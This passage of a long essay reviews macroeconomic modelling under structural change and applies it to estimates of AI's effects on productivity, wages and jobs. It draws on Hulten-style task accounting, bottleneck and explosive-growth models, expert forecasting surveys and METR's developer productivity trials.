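The third example is the Phillips curve. After 2008 unemployment rose and inflation fell less than the curve implied, and in the 2010s unemployment fell and inflation stayed low. Economists called these puzzles the missing disinflation and the missing inflation. A simpler explanation is that the curve had become flatter. Inoue, Rossi and Wang, whom Tabor cites in *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*, estimate that its slope fell by 68% over two decades and began to recover in the pandemic. They don't think monetary policy weakened the link between unemployment and inflation. If they are right,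 the curve has since changed for reasons other than the one Lucas gave.

### Parameters within bounds

Frydman and Tabor don't want to give up on models. In Frydman and Tabor (2022), *Muth’s Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, they propose one in which the structure can change in ways that nobody can assign probabilities to. It starts from a standard equation:

inflation = β × expected inflation next period + κ × output gap

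The output gap is how far output is above or below its normal level, and κ (kappa) is how strongly it affects inflation. They assume that κ changes only now and then, so economists can estimate its value in each past period. They also assume that κ moves to values it has not had before, so economists cannot predict its next value from past ones, and that it always stays within a fixed range of positive numbers.

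The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If each new κ were instead a random draw from one unchanging distribution, the values would still be new every time, but with enough history economists could learn the distribution and put probabilities on the next draw. That would be ordinary risk, whereas Frydman and Tabor mean Knightian uncertainty, in which those probabilities can't be known.

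Suppose that κ in such a model lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and that output is 2% above normal. For given expectations, the output gap then adds between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points to inflation, and the model assigns no probabilities within that range. Two rational people with the same information can disagree, one planning on 0.2 and the other on 0.4, without either making a mistake. Their errors will look predictable in some periods and random in others, as in the survey data.

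If future values of κ really differ from past ones, past estimates cannot justify capping the range at 0.5. A range of 0 to 2 would be safer, but then the same output gap could add anything from nothing to 4 points, and hardly any outcome would count against the model. Frydman and Tabor avoid this problem only by holding the range constant, so their model also has a fixed part that future changes could invalidate.

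### In defence of fixed parameters

*Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, by the economist Tony Yates, points out that DSGE models with changing parameters and variances already exist. Yates had helped to estimate changing DSGE parameters himself. Other DSGE models switch between regimes, such as high and low inflation, with a set probability of moving from one to the other.

Regime-switching models can also explain some of Frydman and Tabor's evidence. Tabor discusses one by Hajdini and Kurmann, in which fully informed, rational forecasters make errors that look predictable afterwards because they could not know in advance whether the regime would change. The main disagreement is over whether past regimes return, and half a century of data containing two or three regimes cannot settle it. A return seems plausible for inflation, since high inflation has come back before. It is harder to identify an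 earlier regime that a new general-purpose technology would bring back.

Knowing that parameters have moved is also of limited use for forecasting. A model can trace a parameter's path up to today, but a forecaster must also decide where it will go next. Economists usually assume that it will stay where it is or take random steps, and random steps bring back the unlimited long-run uncertainty that Lucas described.

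A better defence is that much of economists' work is not forecasting. Suppose a tax cut would raise growth by 0.3 percentage points. The economist in the location-shift example forecasts 2.0% growth without the cut and 2.3% with it, and the true figures are 3.0% and 3.3%. Both forecasts are a point too low, but the 0.3-point difference, which is what the finance minister asked for, is correct. Clements and Hendry, who criticise forecasting models, agree that a model can forecast badly and still have correct implications for policy. They also advise against choosing a model for policy work on the strength of its forecasts.

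As Lucas found, this defence holds only if the shift has left the effect of the tax cut unchanged. A location shift can make a model's forecasts wrong but leave its comparison of policies sound. In Lucas's examples, the forecasts could look accurate until the government acted on the comparison. An economist therefore needs separate evidence that a model can compare policies, because a good forecasting record is evidence only that it can forecast.

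Fixed parameters also help economists notice that something has changed. The British money model gave definite forecasts, which made its failure easy to see, and the failure pointed to the interest rate it had left out. If its parameters had been free to adjust every quarter, they might have absorbed the change without anyone learning its cause.

### Structural change inside a model

Since 2018 the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* has devoted three issues to rebuilding macroeconomic theory. The first assessed DSGE models, and most contributors valued the insight these gave, though some challenged their assumptions. The second, in 2020, gave qualified support to models in which an economy can have more than one equilibrium. The third has 16 papers on structural change, and Vines (2025), in *The rebuilding macroeconomic theory project part III*, sorts them by the cause of the change. Some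 changes come from tipping points, and some from one sector slowly accumulating capital or skills until it outgrows the rest. Others come from outside, as when a government opens its markets, and economists have to change the model to account for them.

The papers criticize the Ramsey model, the standard account of economic growth, in which one representative household plans its saving over an infinite future. Vines thinks that structural change is always possible and that economists should be less confident in policy advice based on the model.

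In one paper, Tomohiro Hirano and Joseph Stiglitz replace the household that lives forever with generations that work, save, retire and die. A worker who wants £100,000 at retirement has to put away £80,000 if savings will grow by 25% in total by then, but only £50,000 if they will double. So when returns are high, people save less, which keeps capital scarce and returns high. When returns are low, people save more, which keeps capital plentiful and returns low. Both situations are stable under some conditions, chiefly that firms cannot easily replace workers with machines or machines with workers.

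An economy like this could move from one situation to the other without any change in tastes or technology, so its structure can change even when its parameters stay constant. Even an economist who had estimated those parameters perfectly would not know which situation to forecast, because the outcome depends on what savers and investors expect of one another.

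## What do economic models of AI hold fixed?

Hirano and Stiglitz model an economy that can change its own structure. Most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from a far simpler method, which multiplies three or four numbers together and which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". They cite estimates that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1% higher than without AI at the low end of that range, and about 40% higher at the high end.

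### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, the whole economy's TFP rises by that improvement times the activity's share of the economy. Suppose reading contracts accounts for 2% of all firms' costs, and software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 0.2% less, so TFP rises by about 0.2%.

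Firms will also respond to the lower price, perhaps by having more contracts read, but for a small change this adds almost nothing. In an efficient economy, people and money already earn about as much where they are as they would elsewhere, so moving a few of them makes little difference. The theorem therefore lets economists ignore how tasks fit together, but it holds only for small changes, and only where monopolies and other distortions are not serious.

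Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI using estimates from other research. Tasks that language models could help with made up 19.9% of the economy. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision. Experiments with writers and customer service staff had found productivity gains of 40% and 14%, an average of 27%. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of such tasks, so AI would reduce their total cost by about 15%.

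0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

The gain is 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the paper's first draft, warned readers not to mistake the ten-year total for an annual rate, and called a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible. The estimate in the paper's published version is 0.66%. Acemoglu argued that even this was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder work, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no clear record of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for this, he lowered the estimate to below 0.55%.

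### The same formula with other inputs

Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. They describe the chatbots of 2023 and earlier, and the 23% figure assumes that AI will get no cheaper for ten years. If AI could instead help with 50% of tasks, firms found it profitable for 60% of those, and it saved 30% of the cost, the gain would be 9%. That is about thirteen times Acemoglu's estimate, although each input has less than tripled.

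Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula but questioned each input. They noted that computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, a rate that would make AI profitable for half of the exposed tasks within a decade. They raised the average productivity gain to 40% by adding an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster and by using the customer service staff's gain after several months instead of their initial gain. They also put the exposed share at 60%, a figure from a study of the abilities that occupations require, and assumed that it also applied to shares of GDP. If the 60% counts whole jobs instead of the individual tasks the formula requires, their estimate is too high.

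The more recent *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) allows for AI that keeps improving. It projects that AI will raise workers' productivity on exposed tasks by an average of 175% over the decade, based on experiments with successive models. It keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% figure but drops the question of whether using AI would be profitable.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Share of those worth using AI for | Saving per task, after the labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
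|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central estimate | 60% | 50% | 22.8% | 6.8% |
| Invented example | 50% | 60% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest estimate | 68% | 80% | 22.8% | 12.4% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | all | 99.8% | 19.9% |

Restoring Acemoglu's 23% would cut the last estimate to below 5%. The 99.8% saving is also suspect because it implies that these tasks would cost almost nothing, yet a worker who gets 2.75 times as much done still spends some time on each.

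Other economists have added detail without changing the method. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* describes an industry-by-industry version, in which AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology sectors, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timetable taken from earlier technologies.

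Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without the formula. Electricity raised European productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and computers raised US growth by 0.8 points from the mid-1990s, so Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. This comparison, too, covers only technologies that succeeded.

Neither side has changed its mind much. In April 2026, Acemoglu said widespread automation would not come in the next few years, according to *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026). Digital Today reported in May that his view was much the same as two years earlier, partly because studies had found no clear effect on employment or layoffs. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported Acemoglu's estimate as roughly 0.55%. Aghion and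 Bunel repeated their own figures in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later Arab News article written with a colleague.

### What the formula leaves out

A task that nobody yet spends money on has a share of zero, so the formula gives it no weight. The trade models had the same problem with goods that two countries did not yet trade. New products therefore raise the true gain above the estimate, though Acemoglu points out that some, such as tools for manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

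Faster research has an effect in the same direction. Aghion and Bunel's estimate covers the production of goods and services but not of ideas, and AI already helps scientists study proteins and find candidates for new materials. They add that laboratories still have to test millions of candidate materials, and that nobody knows how long these effects will take.

Weak competition lowers the estimate. Aghion and Bunel argue that large technology companies helped productivity at first but later discouraged new firms from entering their markets. These companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

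Automating one task may also slow down another, which reduces the saving for the firm as a whole. Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the formula counts half the day as saved. But people may find it easier to debug code they wrote themselves, as Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) points out. If debugging somebody else's code takes 50% longer, the programmer saves only a quarter of the day.

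Delays can also cancel a saving. Suppose a lawyer can review an average of 10 reports a day and colleagues write 8, which arrive at irregular times. A report spends about half a day waiting and under review, according to a standard formula for queues. If colleagues use AI to write 9.5 reports a day, that time rises to two days. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that estimates which multiply exposure by average savings can overstate what organisations gain, because they miss this kind of congestion and the extra work that undetected errors cause later.

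How the steps are arranged matters as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that firms may give AI a step that a person would do better, because the neighbouring steps already use AI and handing over the whole run saves more. In data on how people use AI, the paper finds that, among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI are more likely to be done by AI too. Better AI might then raise productivity little, or even reduce it for a while, until it can take over a whole run of steps. An estimate that adds up the gains from each task separately would be too high before that point and could be too low after it.

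### When the change is large

In 2019, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the effects of changes too large for Hulten's theorem. The effects depend on σ, the elasticity from the trade models, which here measures how readily the economy switches between tasks. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, a hospital with unlimited X-rays but the same number of surgeons can't do many more operations.

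Suppose a task takes up 20% of all spending, labour is the only input, and AI multiplies output per hour on that task by x. The exact result is:

output = (0.2 × x^(σ−1) + 0.8)^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

| Output per hour on the task, multiplied by | Gain by Hulten's formula | Exact gain, σ = 0.5 | Exact gain, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 26% |
| 10 | 180% | 34% | 356% |
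| Any number, without limit | No limit | 56% | No limit |

The formula is accurate enough for the gains in Acemoglu's experiments, whatever the value of σ, but it is useless for a tenfold gain. If tasks are complements, the other 80% of the work holds output back, and even making the task free raises output by only 56%. Baqaee and Farhi found that complements weaken the effects of good shocks in this way and magnify the effects of bad ones. With σ at 0.5, the inputs in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* would produce a gain of about 10%, half of what multiplication gives.

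Economists disagree on the value of σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 but notes that estimates fall both below and above 1. In one of its scenarios, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030, performs 40% of the work on them, and cuts the cost of that work by about 36%. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, and the exact solution gives 2.9%. The approximation is therefore a minor problem for moderate scenarios, and the inputs matter much more.

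Bottlenecks also affect workers. The Australian Treasury lecture *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026) describes a more hopeful result from Gans and Goldfarb's work on jobs with closely linked tasks. When AI takes over some of the tasks, workers have more time for the rest and do them better, so their pay can rise while automation is partial. Using a different model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (2026) that economy-wide productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few people do.

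### A ceiling that better AI does not raise

A current estimate makes bottlenecks its main assumption. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold positions in AI companies, measure "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can do from start to finish. They combine it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, if a person must still do a fifth of a job, the job can go at most five times as fast, however fast the AI is.

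| Work | Share AI can do | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 12% | 1.1 times |
| Information, technology and finance | 68% | 3.1 times |
| Customer service | 75% | 4 times |

Verschuere and Cameron use these ceilings and the speed at which firms adopt AI to forecast about $2 trillion of extra US output in the long run and the loss of around 20 million jobs. They say that better AI will not raise the ceilings, because the remaining work is physical, reserved for people by regulation, or dependent on relationships.

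Some of these limits could last for decades, but the model treats them all as permanent. A law about who may sign a diagnosis can change. Construction's 12% depends on what robots can do, which could change as AI and machinery improve. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes the related objection that published estimates of the human share measure how people spend their time now, while applying Amdahl's law requires the smallest share that would have to stay human. Frey and Osborne's experts made a similar assumption about creative and social work.

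History suggests that models should, above all, let the share of tasks done by machines vary. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over a new task, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Improving machines for the same tasks soon runs into bottlenecks, and most growth came from giving machines more of the tasks.

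Verschuere and Cameron offer some evidence for their measure. The most exposed sectors are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and exposure accounts for about 70% of the differences between sectors. But these sectors include technology and finance, which differ from construction in many other ways, and a comparison with the earlier trend doesn't separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Even if AI caused the whole gain, that would support the ranking of sectors but provide little evidence about whether the ceilings are permanent.

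### Growth without a limit

Standard growth models can also produce enormous effects when machines replace labour completely, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2017 paper.

In a normal economy, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines need no workers, that limit disappears, and output is A times the number of machines, where A is the level of technology. If people invest 20% of output in new machines and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines grows at a yearly rate of 0.2 × A − 0.05. When A is 0.35, growth is 2% a year. If A doubles to 0.7, growth is 9%, and if it doubles again, 23%. Steady technical progress, which produces steady growth in an ordinary model, makes growth accelerate in this one.

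Replacing researchers can have a stronger effect still. Many growth models assume that ideas get harder to find:

growth of A = c × research input ÷ A^β

The larger β is, the faster discoveries become harder to make. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows. If AI does the research and A measures how good the AI is, research input rises with A, and growth becomes c × A^(1−β). Suppose the first doubling of A takes twelve months.

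| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the top row, the doublings come so fast that A becomes infinite after about 41 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this outcome. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy before then, but it doesn't show when.

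A small difference in β can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows down. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate for the whole US economy that corresponds to a β of about 2.9, at which each doubling would take 3.6 times as long as the last. β could be quite different for AI software, and there is no long record of AI doing AI research from which to estimate it.

In recent models, research input also rises less simply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds bottlenecks in human work, computing power and data, any of which could break the loop, but also lets a growing economy pay for more computers and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the usual model for treating better AI as equivalent to more copies of weaker AI, which would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec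 Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI gets out of each computer.

The choice of what to include in a model can determine its result, whatever the parameter values. Korinek and colleagues found that AI's effect on research would be tiny even in their most extreme scenario, with the stock of ideas only 0.6% higher by 2030. In their model, research receives a fixed share of GDP, so a richer economy does more of it, but the discoveries do not make AI better at research. They acknowledge that this rules out explosive growth and that their figure is probably a lower bound. Their 2030 horizon is also too short for an ordinary increase in research to have much effect.

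### When wages fall

Wages can collapse while output grows rapidly. If a machine can do everything a worker can and costs £2 an hour, employers have no reason to pay the worker more than that. In 2024 Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed that wages collapse in a growth model once machines can do every task. Wages may start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines.

None of the scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, for an institute run by Anthropic, includes full automation. GDP in 2030 is higher than it would be without AI by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the middle one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34%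 higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

Automation that saves a firm little money can be worse for wages than automation that saves a lot. A firm that replaces £100 of labour with a £90 machine takes £100 away from workers but makes the economy only £10 richer, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so automation". A cheaper machine would displace the same workers but leave more income to spend on things that other people make.

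Wages also depend on how quickly investors supply new machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. If every use of AI replaced a worker and created no new tasks, and AI cut costs by 36%, the average wage would rise, by their approximate formula, as long as capital rose by at least 2.7% for every 1% rise in the rental price. Their assumed 3% is just above that minimum. If AI cut costs by only 10%, the minimum would be about 15%, so the average wage would fall under their assumption.

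Their model also assumes that robots do not improve and that people who lose their jobs do not reduce demand by spending less. Both assumptions could matter a great deal. The second rules out the kind of downward spiral that the Citrini essay imagined.

### Consumers, preferences and property

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued in 2026 that economists rarely think to list the most important assumptions in economic models of AI. Kulveit says economists let parameters change but assume the basic structure of the economy will survive. In Kulveit's view, this assumption worked for earlier technologies but will not work for AI that can do whatever people can.

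Standard models assume that only people consume. Firms pursue profit, but the profit goes to human owners, who spend it on things they want. If AI systems came to own assets and spend money on their own goals, GDP could rise without people consuming more.

Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants by explaining things or showing her something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because their preferences are so easy to change. If AI could shape what adults want, somebody's choice of a product would be weak evidence that it made them better off. The Australian lecture raises a milder worry, that people's choices may reveal less about their preferences once AI helps them choose.

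Economic models of AI may also hold property rights fixed. Ownership of a house or a share is often an entry in a database, which has force because a state is able and willing to defend it. A model that assumes secure property for the next fifty years therefore also assumes that power will be held by a state that can and will defend those entries.

Kulveit applies the same criticism to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People sometimes cite it to argue that humans will always have work. The more capable party leaves some work to the other because its own time is scarce. But if anyone can start another copy of an AI system, its time is only as scarce as the computer it runs on. People could still trade with it, but their wage would be no higher than the cost of running the copy, which might be far too little to live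 on. This result already appears in Korinek and Suh's model, so the criticism applies to how people use the principle rather than to growth theory.

Kulveit illustrates how such assumptions compound with a hypothetical analysis that makes ten of them, each 60% likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the assumptions as independent, and Kulveit also supposes that an error in any one of them would overturn the result.

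Other researchers replied that several of the main conclusions do not depend on these assumptions. Growth explodes in the models because machines make more machines and better ideas, whoever consumes the output. Workers' share of income falls because machines do the work, whether or not anyone has influenced what people want. When one critic asked for a clear example of a model whose conclusion fails once AI systems can be consumers, Kulveit pointed to Acemoglu's estimate and to an essay by Philip Trammell on capital in the next century. Acemoglu's estimate is a weak example because it covers what AI tools will do by 2034, so it would have to account for AI systems that own things only if such systems arrive by then. If they do, the estimate will already have failed for simpler reasons, such as wrong inputs.

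Conclusions about whether people will be better off are much more vulnerable than conclusions about output, because they depend on what people value as well as what they earn. Spencer (2026) notes in *Rethinking the economics of AI* that standard theory treats work purely as a burden, so losing a job hurts only through lost income. Economists such as Acemoglu now accept that work can matter for its own sake, though Spencer thinks they have begun to overlook how unpleasant many jobs are.

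These conclusions also depend on who owns the machines and who can tax them. Verschuere and Cameron calculate that AI will generate enough government revenue to support everyone it displaces without new programmes. Their result holds only if governments can still collect the revenue and choose to spend it on displaced workers.

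## What do experts now expect AI to do to the economy, and what has happened so far?

Estimates of AI's economic effects depend on how capable AI becomes and on how the economy responds. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about each separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

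Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour to complete the survey, which took eight hours on average, but only 147 of the 4,866 they invited finished it. The 69 economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region. They had also invited a group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 came from that group.

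### Three scenarios and their consequences

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave each a probability. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
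| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robo-taxis that can drive anywhere people can | 47.4 | 42.4 | 41.0 |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0 | 12.6 | 18.1 |

The AI experts put 62% on moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

Everyone then forecast how they actually expected the US economy to develop, and how it would develop under each of the three scenarios. The table gives the median economist's overall forecasts and those for the rapid scenario. The ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so economists thought the outcome had about an 80% chance of falling inside them.

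| | Recent value | Expected, 2030 | If rapid, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | If rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average (%) | 2.4 | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| Labour productivity growth (%) | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Adults working or looking for work (%) | 62.6 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 55.0 (45.5–61) |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households (%) | 71.2 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

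The expected growth rate of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were close to 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' central forecasts have precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists in the rapid scenario, at 5.3% by 2050, but no group's forecast was close to the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

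Karger and colleagues also estimate that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. In the slow scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work falls to 59.2%, largely because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario it falls another 4.2 points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. This figure measures the drop in the labour force rather than jobs, so it includes people who would otherwise have been looking for work and anyone who retires early because AI has made their shares valuable.

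Economists and the public disagreed more about policy than about the forecasts. About 72% of economists wanted the government to pay for retraining. Only 14% wanted it to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 57% of the public.

### Why large advances in AI go with small economic changes

Economists expect major advances in AI but almost no change in growth, partly because they think rapid progress is unlikely. The median economist forecast growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Growth would be 1.3 points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, but at a probability of 14%, this raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points.

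Economists expected growth to rise only a little even if AI could outperform people at most tasks. The reason they gave most often was that firms take a long time to adopt new technology, and many cited electricity and personal computers as examples. Even in the rapid scenario, they thought generative AI would assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. Other reasons they gave were shortages of electricity and chips, an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars.

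These arguments are reasonable, but the survey may have encouraged caution. People entered their forecasts on a page that prominently displayed past data, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Forecasters who missed recessions also stayed too close to normal growth, though they had no such prompt.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after pooling the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and dividing the variance (a measure of spread) by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounted for 16.1%,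 and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%.

The 0.3% is probably too low, because the calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. If two economists disagree about which of those is coming, the method counts it as a disagreement about economics. For a rough check using the quartiles of the economists' probabilities, suppose a pessimist about AI gives the slow scenario 60% and the rapid one 6.7%, while an optimist gives them 16.8% and 20%. If both accept the median growth forecast for each scenario, the pessimist will expect growth of 2.3% and the optimist 2.6%. The middle half of the economists' forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, so different views of AI might explain about a third of that gap. Most of the disagreement would still be about economics, but by a much smaller margin.

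Karger and colleagues also concede that people may interpret "rapid" differently. Their respondents most often assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics than the description specified.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement about AI. Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. They called on economists, governments and technology companies to study the effects and build institutions to steer them.

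The signers admit how little they know. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate, referred to "a high level of uncertainty" about the size and timing of the effects, and Cunningham said "we are driving in the fog". The statement describes what "may" and "could" happen without giving probabilities or any numbers for growth or jobs, so no outcome could prove it wrong.

The warning contradicts the survey less than it seems to. Someone can forecast 2.5% growth and sign a warning without contradiction if they see a 14% chance of rapid progress and think growth might then reach 7%. The signers were also self-selected, and some have ties to AI companies. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

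Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest, signed too. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That is compatible with a small productivity gain if much of the displacement is "so-so automation". Other economists are less worried. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

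### Which jobs are exposed?

To see whether AI is affecting jobs, economists usually compare occupations that are more exposed to it with those that are less exposed, so they first have to measure exposure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five ways to do this. Two use records of what people ask the AI assistants Claude and Copilot to do. The other three use human experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task, and counts of job adverts that mention AI skills.

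Slok found that measures of what AI could do give consistently higher scores than measures of what people use it for. The measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A researcher could therefore find that AI is or isn't harming exposed workers, depending on which measure they chose.

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey seem to have paid little attention to how exposed occupations are to language models. Their predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 had no visible relationship to a standard measure of that exposure. Most expected manual occupations such as assembly work to shrink, and they were more hopeful about office professionals.

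### A forecast that experts got backwards

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on work without relying on an exposure score. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran one at METR in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

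The researchers described the trial to outside experts and asked them to predict the result. For a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, the economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts both implied 37 minutes with it. The programmers' own forecast implied 46. The actual result was equivalent to 71 minutes, 19% longer than without AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

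Most earlier experiments had found large gains, but on easier tasks. Aghion and Bunel's estimate for the whole economy used a 56% gain from an experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the language models' training data. The METR programmers knew their own projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The METR trial was also small, with a confidence interval running from 2% to 39% more time with AI, and it tested tools that are now well out of date.

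METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new participants, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. As a technology improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to go without it in a control group.

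Other methods give higher figures but are more prone to error. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI made seven METR staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks where they used it, and called this a soft upper bound on the real gain. METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. An economist who put the threefold speed-up into the task formula would therefore overstate the gain. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

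### Forecasts of AI itself

Experts overestimated what AI would do for those programmers, but most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. The best evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, because its organisers set the questions before anyone knew the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants expected on three standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated the models most.

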